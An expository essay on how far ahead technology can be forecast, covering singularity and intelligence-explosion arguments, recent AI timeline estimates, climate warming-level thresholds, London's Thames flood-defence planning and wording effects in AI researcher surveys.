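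Wording doesn't help when nobody has thought of the function. Bellamy's contemporaries could ask about faster travel because they travelled, but hardly any of them would have thought to ask about attacks on computer networks. A forecaster can at best leave room for such things, for example by asking how likely it is that by 2076 the world will get more than a tenth of its electricity from a source that nobody had described by 2026. That question has a date and a threshold, and it can be settled in 2076, but her only basis for an answer would be how often such sources have appeared before.

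## Does faster technological change shorten the useful horizon?

Faster technological change doesn't shorten the useful horizon by itself, and it can even make a milestone's date easier to forecast. Forecasts get worse when nobody knows how fast the change will be, and they can become worthless when a trend breaks. The rough estimates of how much technology is still uninvented assumed a steady rate of invention. If the rate rises, the next fifty years will contain more change than the last fifty, and some writers conclude that forecasters should measure a horizon by the amount of change in it instead of in years.

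### Fifty years that hold 140

Suppose technology changes at ten times the old pace during one of the next five decades and at the old pace during the other four. The fast decade brings 100 years' worth of change and the others bring 40, so a forecast for 2076 has to cover 140 years of change at the old pace.

Suppose also that a forecaster can make useful predictions across at most fifty years of such change. If the fast decade starts in 2036, she uses ten of those years before it begins and the other forty in the next four calendar years, so her horizon ends in 2040. If it starts in 2066, her horizon ends in 2067. She can't work out the year her horizon ends without knowing when the fast decade begins, which is itself a question about dates.

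Any allowance for faster change also has to be specific to what is being forecast, because not everything speeds up together. A demographer can still start a forecast for 2076 from the people already born, however fast computers improve.

### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's curve

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that prediction fails once machines become more intelligent than people. He reasoned that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die. More intelligent machines would be faster still, including at designing their successors. He called the arrival of such machines the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction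 writers who extrapolated carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Yet Vinge was willing to predict when people would reach the wall. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if he was wrong, people would see hardware performance level off in the early 2000s. So he relied on a trend to date the event, although he didn't trust any trend to continue beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Vinge built on, had thought a machine with superhuman intelligence would more likely than not be built before 2000.

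The future after superhuman intelligence may be easier to predict than Vinge suggested. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, people might foresee what a superhuman machine will achieve, if they know its goal, without foreseeing how. Vinge himself went on to predict that superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and copy and merge parts of themselves.

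The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a similar acceleration but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about forecasting. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. If progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second and so on, the century's total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) years, or 20,460. The total for the first fifty years is 620. Because Kurzweil treated the doubling as a law, he still named dates despite the acceleration, and in 2005 he put the Singularity in 2045.

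His evidence for a general law included lists of milestones that get closer together towards the present. But people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will seem to show change speeding up.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, offer a mechanism for the acceleration, with numbers that a critic can dispute one at a time. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

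1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
3. AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades. After that, total effort will grow at something like AI's rate.
4. Suppose that by then training runs can't get any larger and AI doesn't improve its own software in a self-sustaining way. AI effort would still grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.
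5. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
6. Slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the requirement, perhaps to 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. (At one point they put the low estimate of AI's growth at ten billion, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to ten million.)

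The figure of 600 is roughly what a simple growth model implies. If human effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep progress steady, it grows about fifty-fold over a century. Making the same progress ten times as fast takes at least ten times that effort, or about 500 times the starting level.

The last step has a thousandfold margin, so whether the true requirement is 600 or 2,000 matters little compared with whether cheap AI effort can make up for whatever research is short of. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises models that just add up research effort, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit progress, however many copies of the AI are running.

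MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and particle physics will speed up less than mathematics and computer science, but argue that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can supply a century's worth even if medicine stands still. That may be true, but the average doesn't help someone forecasting medicine, where the next decade might bring twelve years' worth of progress while software gets several hundred.

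People would not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A ten-year forecast of weapons could become as hard as a hundred-year one is today, although election dates and school terms would be no harder to forecast than they are now.

### Slow factories and flat productivity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that the last step takes decades, however quickly the methods improve. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty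 years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

That survey predates the coding agents of 2025, but newer evidence points the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, or less than half a per cent a year.

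Economists who look at longer periods have found no general acceleration. Robert Gordon calculated that American total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity figures miss some improvements, such as free online services, and there is no agreed way to convert them into years of technological change. Even so, if the pace of change had doubled every decade, the figures should show it clearly.

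These results are a serious problem for Kurzweil's view that change has accelerated throughout history. They are less relevant to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which concerns what happens after AI matches human researchers. Slow adoption would preserve our ability to forecast what most people will use in twenty years, but not things that matter even in small numbers, as the first nuclear bombs did. Surveyed AI researchers seem to expect a long delay too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

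### How far informed forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, three months after its previous forecast, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

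The change came partly from new models, which could handle longer tasks than the two had expected, and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement of what an automated coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. After seeing one impressive model, he lowered the task length to one year. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as he estimates, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

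In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the previous year, and judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. Halstead gave a probability of 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures because they seemed overconfident.

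Since August, all these dates have been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out delays from laws, voluntary pauses and local opposition, so a forecaster who wants to know what will actually happen has to add them. Cunningham and colleagues say local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

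An automated coder would not necessarily make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Making the algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. For this acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

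Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 per cent per point. The estimate uses a report by engineers at the AI company Anthropic that its Claude models made them four times as productive, when the models had gained 16 points since coding agents appeared in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely exaggerated. If productivity only doubled, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, the gain is 4 to 5 per cent per point. But an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models, and they believe that the gain per point is rising.

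Kokotajlo could therefore be right about 2028 even if the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Progress might also accelerate for only a year or two, instead of a decade, and then slow down, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if software already runs at half the maximum speed its hardware allows, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

In Tadepalli's newer estimate, research sustains its own acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. This requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does with each unit of computing power. Each has a rate of return that must exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Research sustains its acceleration in none of the fifth of simulations with the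 slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of return for efficiency differ by a factor of ten.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more inclined to expect an acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they say AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, returns stayed at their historical level and no other bottleneck appeared. But they allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

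### What speed does to a forecast

A fast trend makes dates easier to forecast if one knows its rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead give a simple method for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. They take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling until the factor reaches 20. Kokotajlo estimates that the factor is 2 today and that the remainder doubles every five months, which puts the milestone 21 months away, in about May 2028. But he treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's factor, so AI may be making programmers only 4 per cent faster. The table shows the wait for each factor, at his doubling time and two slower ones.

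| Doubling time | Wait if today's factor is 2 | Wait if today's factor is 1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 year | 4.2 years | 8.9 years |
| 2 years | 8.5 years | 17.8 years |

Whether AI makes programmers 4 or 100 per cent faster is a large uncertainty about the present. It shifts the forecast date by two years if the doubling time is five months, and by nine years if the doubling time is two years. Transistors were easier to date than aluminium for the same reason. The AI Futures Project expects something similar of its own forecasts, which will probably become more confident if the dates move closer and may become less confident if they move further away.

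Uncertainty about the rate of change makes every forecast less precise. In the simple version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the fifty-year error for solar panel costs is a factor of 5.7. If the future rate is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around the yearly fall of 10 per cent, the error grows to a factor of 21. The horizon for forecasting the cost to within a factor of three then shrinks from 28 years to 16.

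The trend forecast still beats "no change" at every horizon, because uncertainty about the rate adds the same amount to the expected squared error of both. A user who needs a given precision can't forecast as far ahead, but the trend forecast remains informative at any horizon.

A break in the trend can create a maximum informative horizon. Suppose costs stop falling after twenty years. Leaving random shocks aside, a forecast that extends the trend will be closer until year 40 than one that assumes no change. After that, the trend forecast includes more than twenty years of decline that never happened, and the no-change forecast is closer. When a trend stops, the maximum informative horizon is therefore about twice the time until it stops.

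A sudden acceleration does less harm by this standard. If fifty years bring 140 years' worth of change at the old rate, a forecaster who extended the old trend is off by ninety years' worth, while one who expected no change is off by all 140. The old trend is very inaccurate but still has the right direction. It stops being informative if the quantity reverses direction, as muzzle energy did when armies adopted smaller bullets, or if the quantity is no longer related to what people care about. Vinge's wall is a break of this last kind. Once machines choose what to build, regularities in what people chose to build may no longer apply, although physical limits still would.

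Forecasters can't rely on the curve to show that a break is coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and in which progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself. Forecasters can still estimate the probability of a break. If a forecaster thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that her model will stop applying, it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Her forecast for 2076 then depends mostly on what she expects to happen after a break, which she can't infer from the old trend.

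## How do climate and flood planners use thresholds in place of years?

Climate scientists and flood planners use thresholds to separate what they know about the effects of a change from what they know about its timing. They still need dates, because a flood barrier takes decades to plan and build, but they can revise the dates without redoing the rest of the plan. When London's flood planners finished their first full review in 2023, they moved one deadline fifteen years earlier and kept the planned height of the walls the same.

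### Two degrees, with and without a date

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, began publishing its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021. The IPCC organised its findings by emissions scenario, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and global warming level, which is how much warmer the world is than in 1850–1900. Results for a scenario have dates because a scenario assumes a path of emissions over time. A result for a warming level of 2 °C forecasts what will happen if the world warms that much, without giving a year.

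Scientists run a climate model under some scenario and calculate a 20-year running average of global temperature. The IPCC counts the model as reaching 2 °C of warming in the central year of the first 20-year period whose average is that high. Scientists then look at the model's results for a region during those twenty years. One model may reach 2 °C in 2040 and another in 2060, yet southern Europe's climate may be much the same in both at that level of warming.

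A region's warming can be forecast more precisely for a given level of global warming than for a given year. Its warming by a given year is roughly the global warming by then multiplied by the region's warming per degree of global warming. Global warming by a given year varies widely between models. Those used for the Sixth Assessment warm by 1.8 to 5.6 °C when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Regional warming per degree varies less. If, to use invented figures, global warming by 2060 is uncertain by 25 per cent and regional warming per degree by 10 per cent, a regional forecast for 2060 is uncertain by about 27 per cent (the square root of 0.25² + 0.10²), while one for 2 °C of global warming is uncertain by only 10 per cent.

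Using a warming level in place of a year doesn't remove the larger error, which returns when anyone asks when 2 °C will arrive. The IPCC separates the question of how emissions lead to a warming level from the question of what that level does to a region. This separation helps less with rainfall, because in some regions some models project an increase and others a decrease.

Extreme heat shows the difference well. The table covers a spell of heat that a place on land had about once in ten years in the late nineteenth century. It gives the IPCC's estimates of how often such heat will occur at each warming level, and the central estimate of when the world will reach that level under three of the IPCC's scenarios.

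| Warming level | Times per decade | Very low emissions | Intermediate emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 4.1 | about 2034 | about 2030 | about 2027 |
| 2 °C | 5.6 | not by 2100 | about 2052 | about 2041 |
| 4 °C | 9.4 | not by 2100 | not by 2100 | about 2084 |

In the same scenarios, the IPCC's best estimates of warming for 2081–2100 are 1.4 °C with very low emissions, 2.7 °C with intermediate emissions and 4.4 °C with very high emissions. Interpolating between the IPCC's figures for heat gives about four, seven and nearly ten hot spells a decade, respectively. Fixing the date therefore gives a range of about four to ten hot spells a decade, while fixing the warming at 2 °C gives a range of only 3.8 to 6.0.

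Even if everyone knew that emissions would follow the intermediate scenario, the IPCC's range for when warming reaches 2 °C would still run from about 2037 to about 2084. A farmer deciding whether to plant olive trees, which live for a century, can use the 5.6 figure without a date, but a hospital deciding when to replace its cooling system also needs a year.

The method is weaker at high levels of warming because not all simulations reach them. Results for 4 °C come only from simulations with high emissions, and disproportionately from models that respond strongly to emissions. If those models also have unusual regional patterns, the figures for 4 °C will differ from those for 2 °C partly because the set of models has changed.

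Forecasters can also leave out the year by tying warming to cumulative emissions. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C, largely regardless of when people emit it. Lafond and colleagues tested similar forecasts, which tied the cost of a technology to how much of it people had produced. The emissions forecast has an advantage over these because the direction of causation is not in dispute.

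### Why sea level needs a year as well

Heat waves depend mostly on how warm the world is at the time. Sea level also depends on how long it has been warm, because the deep ocean takes centuries to heat up and expand, and ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt. The sea could therefore be at different heights at the same 2 °C of warming.

The IPCC expects the sea to rise by about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stays at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stays at 2 °C. By 2100 the rise at either level would probably be around half a metre. Planners therefore need a date as well as a warming level to know how much rise to build for.

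It also matters whether warming is rising or falling when it reaches a threshold. In the IPCC's very low scenario, warming overshoots 1.5 °C, peaking at about 1.6 °C in the middle of the century and falling to 1.4 °C by the end. Heat waves would be roughly as common when the world passed 1.5 °C on the way down as on the way up. But the sea would be higher, because it would have kept rising in between, and melted glaciers would not have grown back. Someone designing a sea wall for "a 1.5 °C world" therefore has to know which of the two crossings to plan for.

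### Has the world passed 1.5 °C?

As of October 2026, global warming has not reached 1.5 °C by the IPCC's rule, which uses a 20-year average. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, put 2024 at about 1.6 °C above the late nineteenth-century level, 2025 slightly below 1.5 °C, and the average for 2023 to 2025 just above 1.5 °C. But temperatures vary from year to year, partly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024. The average for 2006 to 2025 was only about 1.1 °C. The annual figure for 2026 isn't available yet, but no plausible value could raise the 20-year average to 1.5 °C.

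The rule avoids false alarms but delays confirmation. If the 20-year average centred on 2030 turns out to be 1.5 °C, nobody can calculate it until the end of 2040. A government that waited for official confirmation would respond ten years late.

Scientists get round the delay by estimating how much of the present warming people have caused, which removes most of the natural ups and downs. Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators every year, put human-caused warming at 1.36 °C in 2024 and its recent rate at 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, it would cross 1.5 °C around 2029 or 2030. This short-range forecast is used in place of a measurement that will take another decade.

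The expected date for passing 1.5 °C has moved before. According to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C*, the Sixth Assessment put it in the early 2030s unless emissions fell rapidly, at the early end of the 2030–2052 range in the IPCC's 2018 report. Some such shifts come from revised estimates of past warming rather than from additional warming. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* attributes an increase of about 0.1 °C in its estimate since the previous full assessment to new data and better methods, including better coverage of the Arctic. At a warming rate of 0.2 °C a decade, a revision of that size brings the expected date forward by five years.

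A new measurement can also change what a threshold stands for, so choosing a level instead of a year doesn't completely fix what a forecast refers to. Researchers usually calculate impacts from a recent period and then add the warming that came before it. The 2018 report put that earlier warming at 0.87 °C, which left 0.63 °C of further warming to reach 1.5 °C. The Sixth Assessment raised the estimate to 0.94 °C, which left 0.56 °C. The IPCC notes that impacts the 2018 report placed at 1.5 °C therefore now belong slightly higher, at 1.57 °C.

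### How much can a policy cope with?

Flood planners usually want to know whether their existing defences will keep working, a narrower question than the IPCC's. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) studied long-term water management in the Netherlands. They asked how much change each existing policy on flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour could withstand before it no longer met its objectives, and called that point an adaptation tipping point. They observed that most studies instead start with climate scenarios and work forwards to the damage.

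The term "tipping point" is slightly misleading, because nothing in nature has to change abruptly. If a city requires its sea wall to hold against all but a once-in-a-thousand-years storm, the wall's tipping point is the sea level at which it no longer meets that requirement. The wall will work almost exactly as well just after the sea passes that level as it did just before.

Once planners know the tipping point, they can use scenarios to work out when the sea will reach it. If a wall can cope with 50 centimetres of further rise, it lasts 100 years at 5 millimetres a year and 50 years at 10. New projections change the number of years but not the 50 centimetres. Kwadijk and colleagues reported that policymakers found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as how long an existing strategy would remain effective. They also concluded that climate change was more likely to threaten the fresh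 water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding. A government can use that finding to set priorities even if the dates are unreliable.

A tipping point depends on the objective as well as on sea level. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* points out that people often overlook the option of accepting some change and adjusting the objective. A city that lowers its objective to protection against a once-in-a-hundred-years storm moves its tipping point without building anything.

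The threshold may also be set on the wrong quantity. In *Assessment of the Netherlands’ Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change*, Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues found that climate change would significantly increase Dutch flood risk up to about 2050, but economic development would increase it more. A planner who tracked only sea level could miss when the number of people and buildings behind a wall had made the old standard too low.

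Planners then need to know what to do when a policy reaches its limit. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues mapped the options like an underground railway. Each line is a measure, such as raising the dikes, and ends where that measure is no longer good enough. Planners have to switch to another line before it ends. A route across the whole map is called an adaptive pathway.

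The map shows which early choices close off later ones. For example, if houses go up on the only land where a second dike could stand, the line for that dike disappears. Planners can see this without knowing whether they will need the dike in 2060 or 2110. They also choose signs to watch and the values at which they will act or reconsider.

### London's thresholds

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, closes the gates when a storm threatens to push too much water from the North Sea up the estuary. Engineers designed the Barrier in the twentieth century to give full protection until 2030. In 2002 the agency started work on Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century, which it published in 2012.

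In *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, Reeder and Ranger describe how the planners began with the defences and looked for the points at which they would fail. One was the limit of the existing walls and embankments. Another was the sea level at which the Barrier would no longer protect London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Beyond that was the limit of what engineers could achieve by modifying the Barrier. Finally, at about 5 metres, London would become difficult to protect in its present form, and people might have to leave parts of it.

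The planners then attached measures to these limits and joined the measures into routes. This is the route that makes the most of the existing Barrier, with the barrage that replaces it if the water goes too high:

| Rise in extreme water levels | Response |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the Barrier's gates further than usual and restore old walls upstream |
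| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier and raise the defences downstream |
| More than about 2.3 m | Replace the Barrier with a barrage, good for up to 4.2 m |

None of this needs a date, and the approach held up well when the forecasts changed. The planners first put the worst-case rise by 2100 at 4.2 metres, then lowered it to 2.7 after further modelling. Their most likely figure was 0.9 metres. That reduction in the worst case would have upset a plan to build one large barrier for it straight away. Reeder and Ranger report that it didn't change the near-term recommendations here, because every route started with repairing and raising the existing defences.

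Keeping that flexibility by putting off a new barrier may mean paying for expensive repairs to the old one, and it can leave people less well protected for a time. In their appraisal for London, the planners concluded that the time gained outweighed these drawbacks.

Upstream of the Barrier, the limit is a number of closures. The walls there hold back ordinary high tides, and the gates deal with the rest. As the sea rises, the Environment Agency will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and disrupts shipping. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's ten-year monitoring review, sets the manageable limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, mostly because the river was in flood. As with 1.5 °C, one such year does not mean the limit has been crossed, because the limit is an average. Only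 two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures.

### How the thresholds became years

To give landowners and councils a deadline, the agency has to combine each threshold with a projection of sea level and with an estimate of where the water stands now. It also has to allow for the time it takes to plan and build. It monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update, in 2023, changed the deadlines as follows:

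| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose what will follow the present Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream again | 2100 | 2090 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rates the original plan anticipated. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911.

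The monitoring review points to changes in the calculation instead. The agency had adopted a higher projection, the top scenario from the official British projections of 2018, in which the sea at Southend rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It had also raised its estimate of present water levels for ordinary spring tides, which determine how often the Barrier closes, so the upstream walls would reach their limit sooner. It had lowered its estimate for rare storm tides, which counteracted the higher projection downstream, and these two changes alone might have allowed a later deadline there.

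The date for choosing the Barrier's successor is now ten years earlier because of a better estimate of how long the project will take, not because of new information about the sea. The successor still has to be working by 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* allows thirty years for planning, approval and construction, where the old plan allowed twenty.

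These deadlines are deliberately early. The sea rose by about 10 centimetres between 1990 and 2018, so reaching a total of 1.15 metres by 2100 would require an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year from then on, more than three times the recent rate. A further 50 centimetres of sea level rise, about as much as some upstream walls need to be raised in the first round, would take 39 years at that pace and 139 at the recent one. The agency plans for the top scenario because acting too late could cause extreme damage. Its 2050 deadline therefore resembles the year by which a careful forecaster gives an event a small chance of happening, not a 50 per cent chance.

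Reeder and Ranger call the approach "scenario neutral" because decisions don't require the probabilities of different climate scenarios. That is fair for the choice of routes and the early repairs, but less convincing for the successor to the Barrier. It would open thirty years after the decision to build it, so planners have to judge how far the sea will rise in the meantime. The two rates above give rises of 11 and 38 centimetres. Planners can express the decision point as a sea level, but choosing that level requires a thirty-year forecast.

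Waiting for an unmistakable rise in closures would also be risky. By 2020 the number of closures had not risen by a statistically significant amount, because it varies so much with the weather, long tidal cycles and river floods. The number also depends on how accurately the agency forecasts the next day's tide, because it closes the gates as a precaution when it is unsure. Its projections assume that by 2040 it will predict every high tide to within 20 centimetres. If it can't, and the precautionary closures continue, it may have to raise the upstream walls earlier.

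The review also changed the agency's view of the options. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. Ten years later, the options' costs and benefits had become so similar that the agency kept all of them open, including flood storage, which Reeder and Ranger had described as ruled out by detailed modelling. If the agency had committed to one in 2012, it would have relied on a ranking that didn't last. But keeping the options open ties up land, because until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the sites for all of them in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

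In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency also expects that London will need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships by 2120, whichever option it chooses in the meantime. By then the gates may have to close on many ordinary high tides, and raising the upstream walls again would change the riverside too much. Later reviews may well revise the projection behind that date, but the need for such a barrier is a safer forecast, because the sea keeps rising for centuries in every scenario the agency considers.

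## Do forecasters answer differently when asked for a year and for a capability?

London's flood planners can turn a sea level into a year because they have a projection that connects the two. AI researchers have no such projection for when machines will outperform people, so they rely on judgement, and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers asked to name the year expect this milestone about twice as soon as those asked to give probabilities for listed years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by 69 years.

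### Seventeen years or thirty-four

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent of those it could reach. One milestone in the survey was "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

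AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two forms of the question. Half got an arrival question and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of reaching the milestone to rise to 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half got a fixed-date question and estimated the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last figure was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey that AI Impacts has kept so that the surveys remain comparable.) Of the 1,714 people who answered, roughly 850 got each form.

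Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years for people who got the arrival question and after 34 years for those who got the fixed-date question. The headline figure of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such wording usually shifts forecasts by ten to 15 years, less than the 17-year gap here. The fixed-date question also produced later forecasts in 2016 (352 respondents) and 2022 (738 respondents).

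The curve-fitting didn't create the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as people had typed them. These are the medians:

| Years after the survey | Arrival question | Fixed-date question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

People who got the fixed-date question took twice as long to reach 10 per cent, and twice as long again to reach 50.

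If every researcher had a consistent arrival curve in mind, anyone whose probability reached 50 per cent within 20 years would also give at least 50 per cent when asked about 20 years. About half of the arrival group said 20 years or less. Because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, about half of the other group should then have given at least 50 per cent for 20 years, but their median answer was 30 per cent. This reasoning holds for curves of any shape, however much the researchers disagree with one another. With some 850 people in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation. Many respondents therefore can't have been using such a curve. They probably worked out an answer on the spot, and the question affected it.

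Nobody has established how forecasters arrived at these answers. They may start from an obvious value and adjust too little. Someone asked for a year would start from today and choose a year that is too early, while someone asked for the probability of an unprecedented event would start from zero and give a probability that is too low. Forecasters may also take the listed years as a hint about the plausible range and spread their probabilities across it. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by offering some people 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100. If the probability for 20 years depended on the other years listed, that would support the second explanation.

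The gap also appears for more modest milestones. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could replace a shop assistant, people who were given dates and asked for probabilities had a median answer of 50 per cent by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent, about 85 per cent chose 2043 or earlier.

### Every task and every job

AI Impacts also asked 774 of the respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast reached a 50 per cent probability in 2116, compared with 2047 for machines being able to do every task.

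This order is very hard to defend. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including coordinating the other tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what part of the job would be left. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or only slightly later if whole jobs involve something that a list of tasks leaves out.

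A common explanation is that companies take time to adopt new machines. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the definitions of both milestones included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have overlooked it, but 69 years would still be a long delay. Countries took 45 years on average to adopt the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study, many of which were not better and cheaper than the alternative at everything. The median survey respondent also gave an 80 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with shops and hospitals needing another four decades after that to catch up.

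The two questions also differed in that only the one about tasks included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average probability for all occupations reaches 20 per cent in 2051, when the probability for all tasks is already above 50 per cent. For this assumption alone to explain the gap, respondents would have to give disruption at least a 60 per cent chance of stopping progress by the middle of the century.

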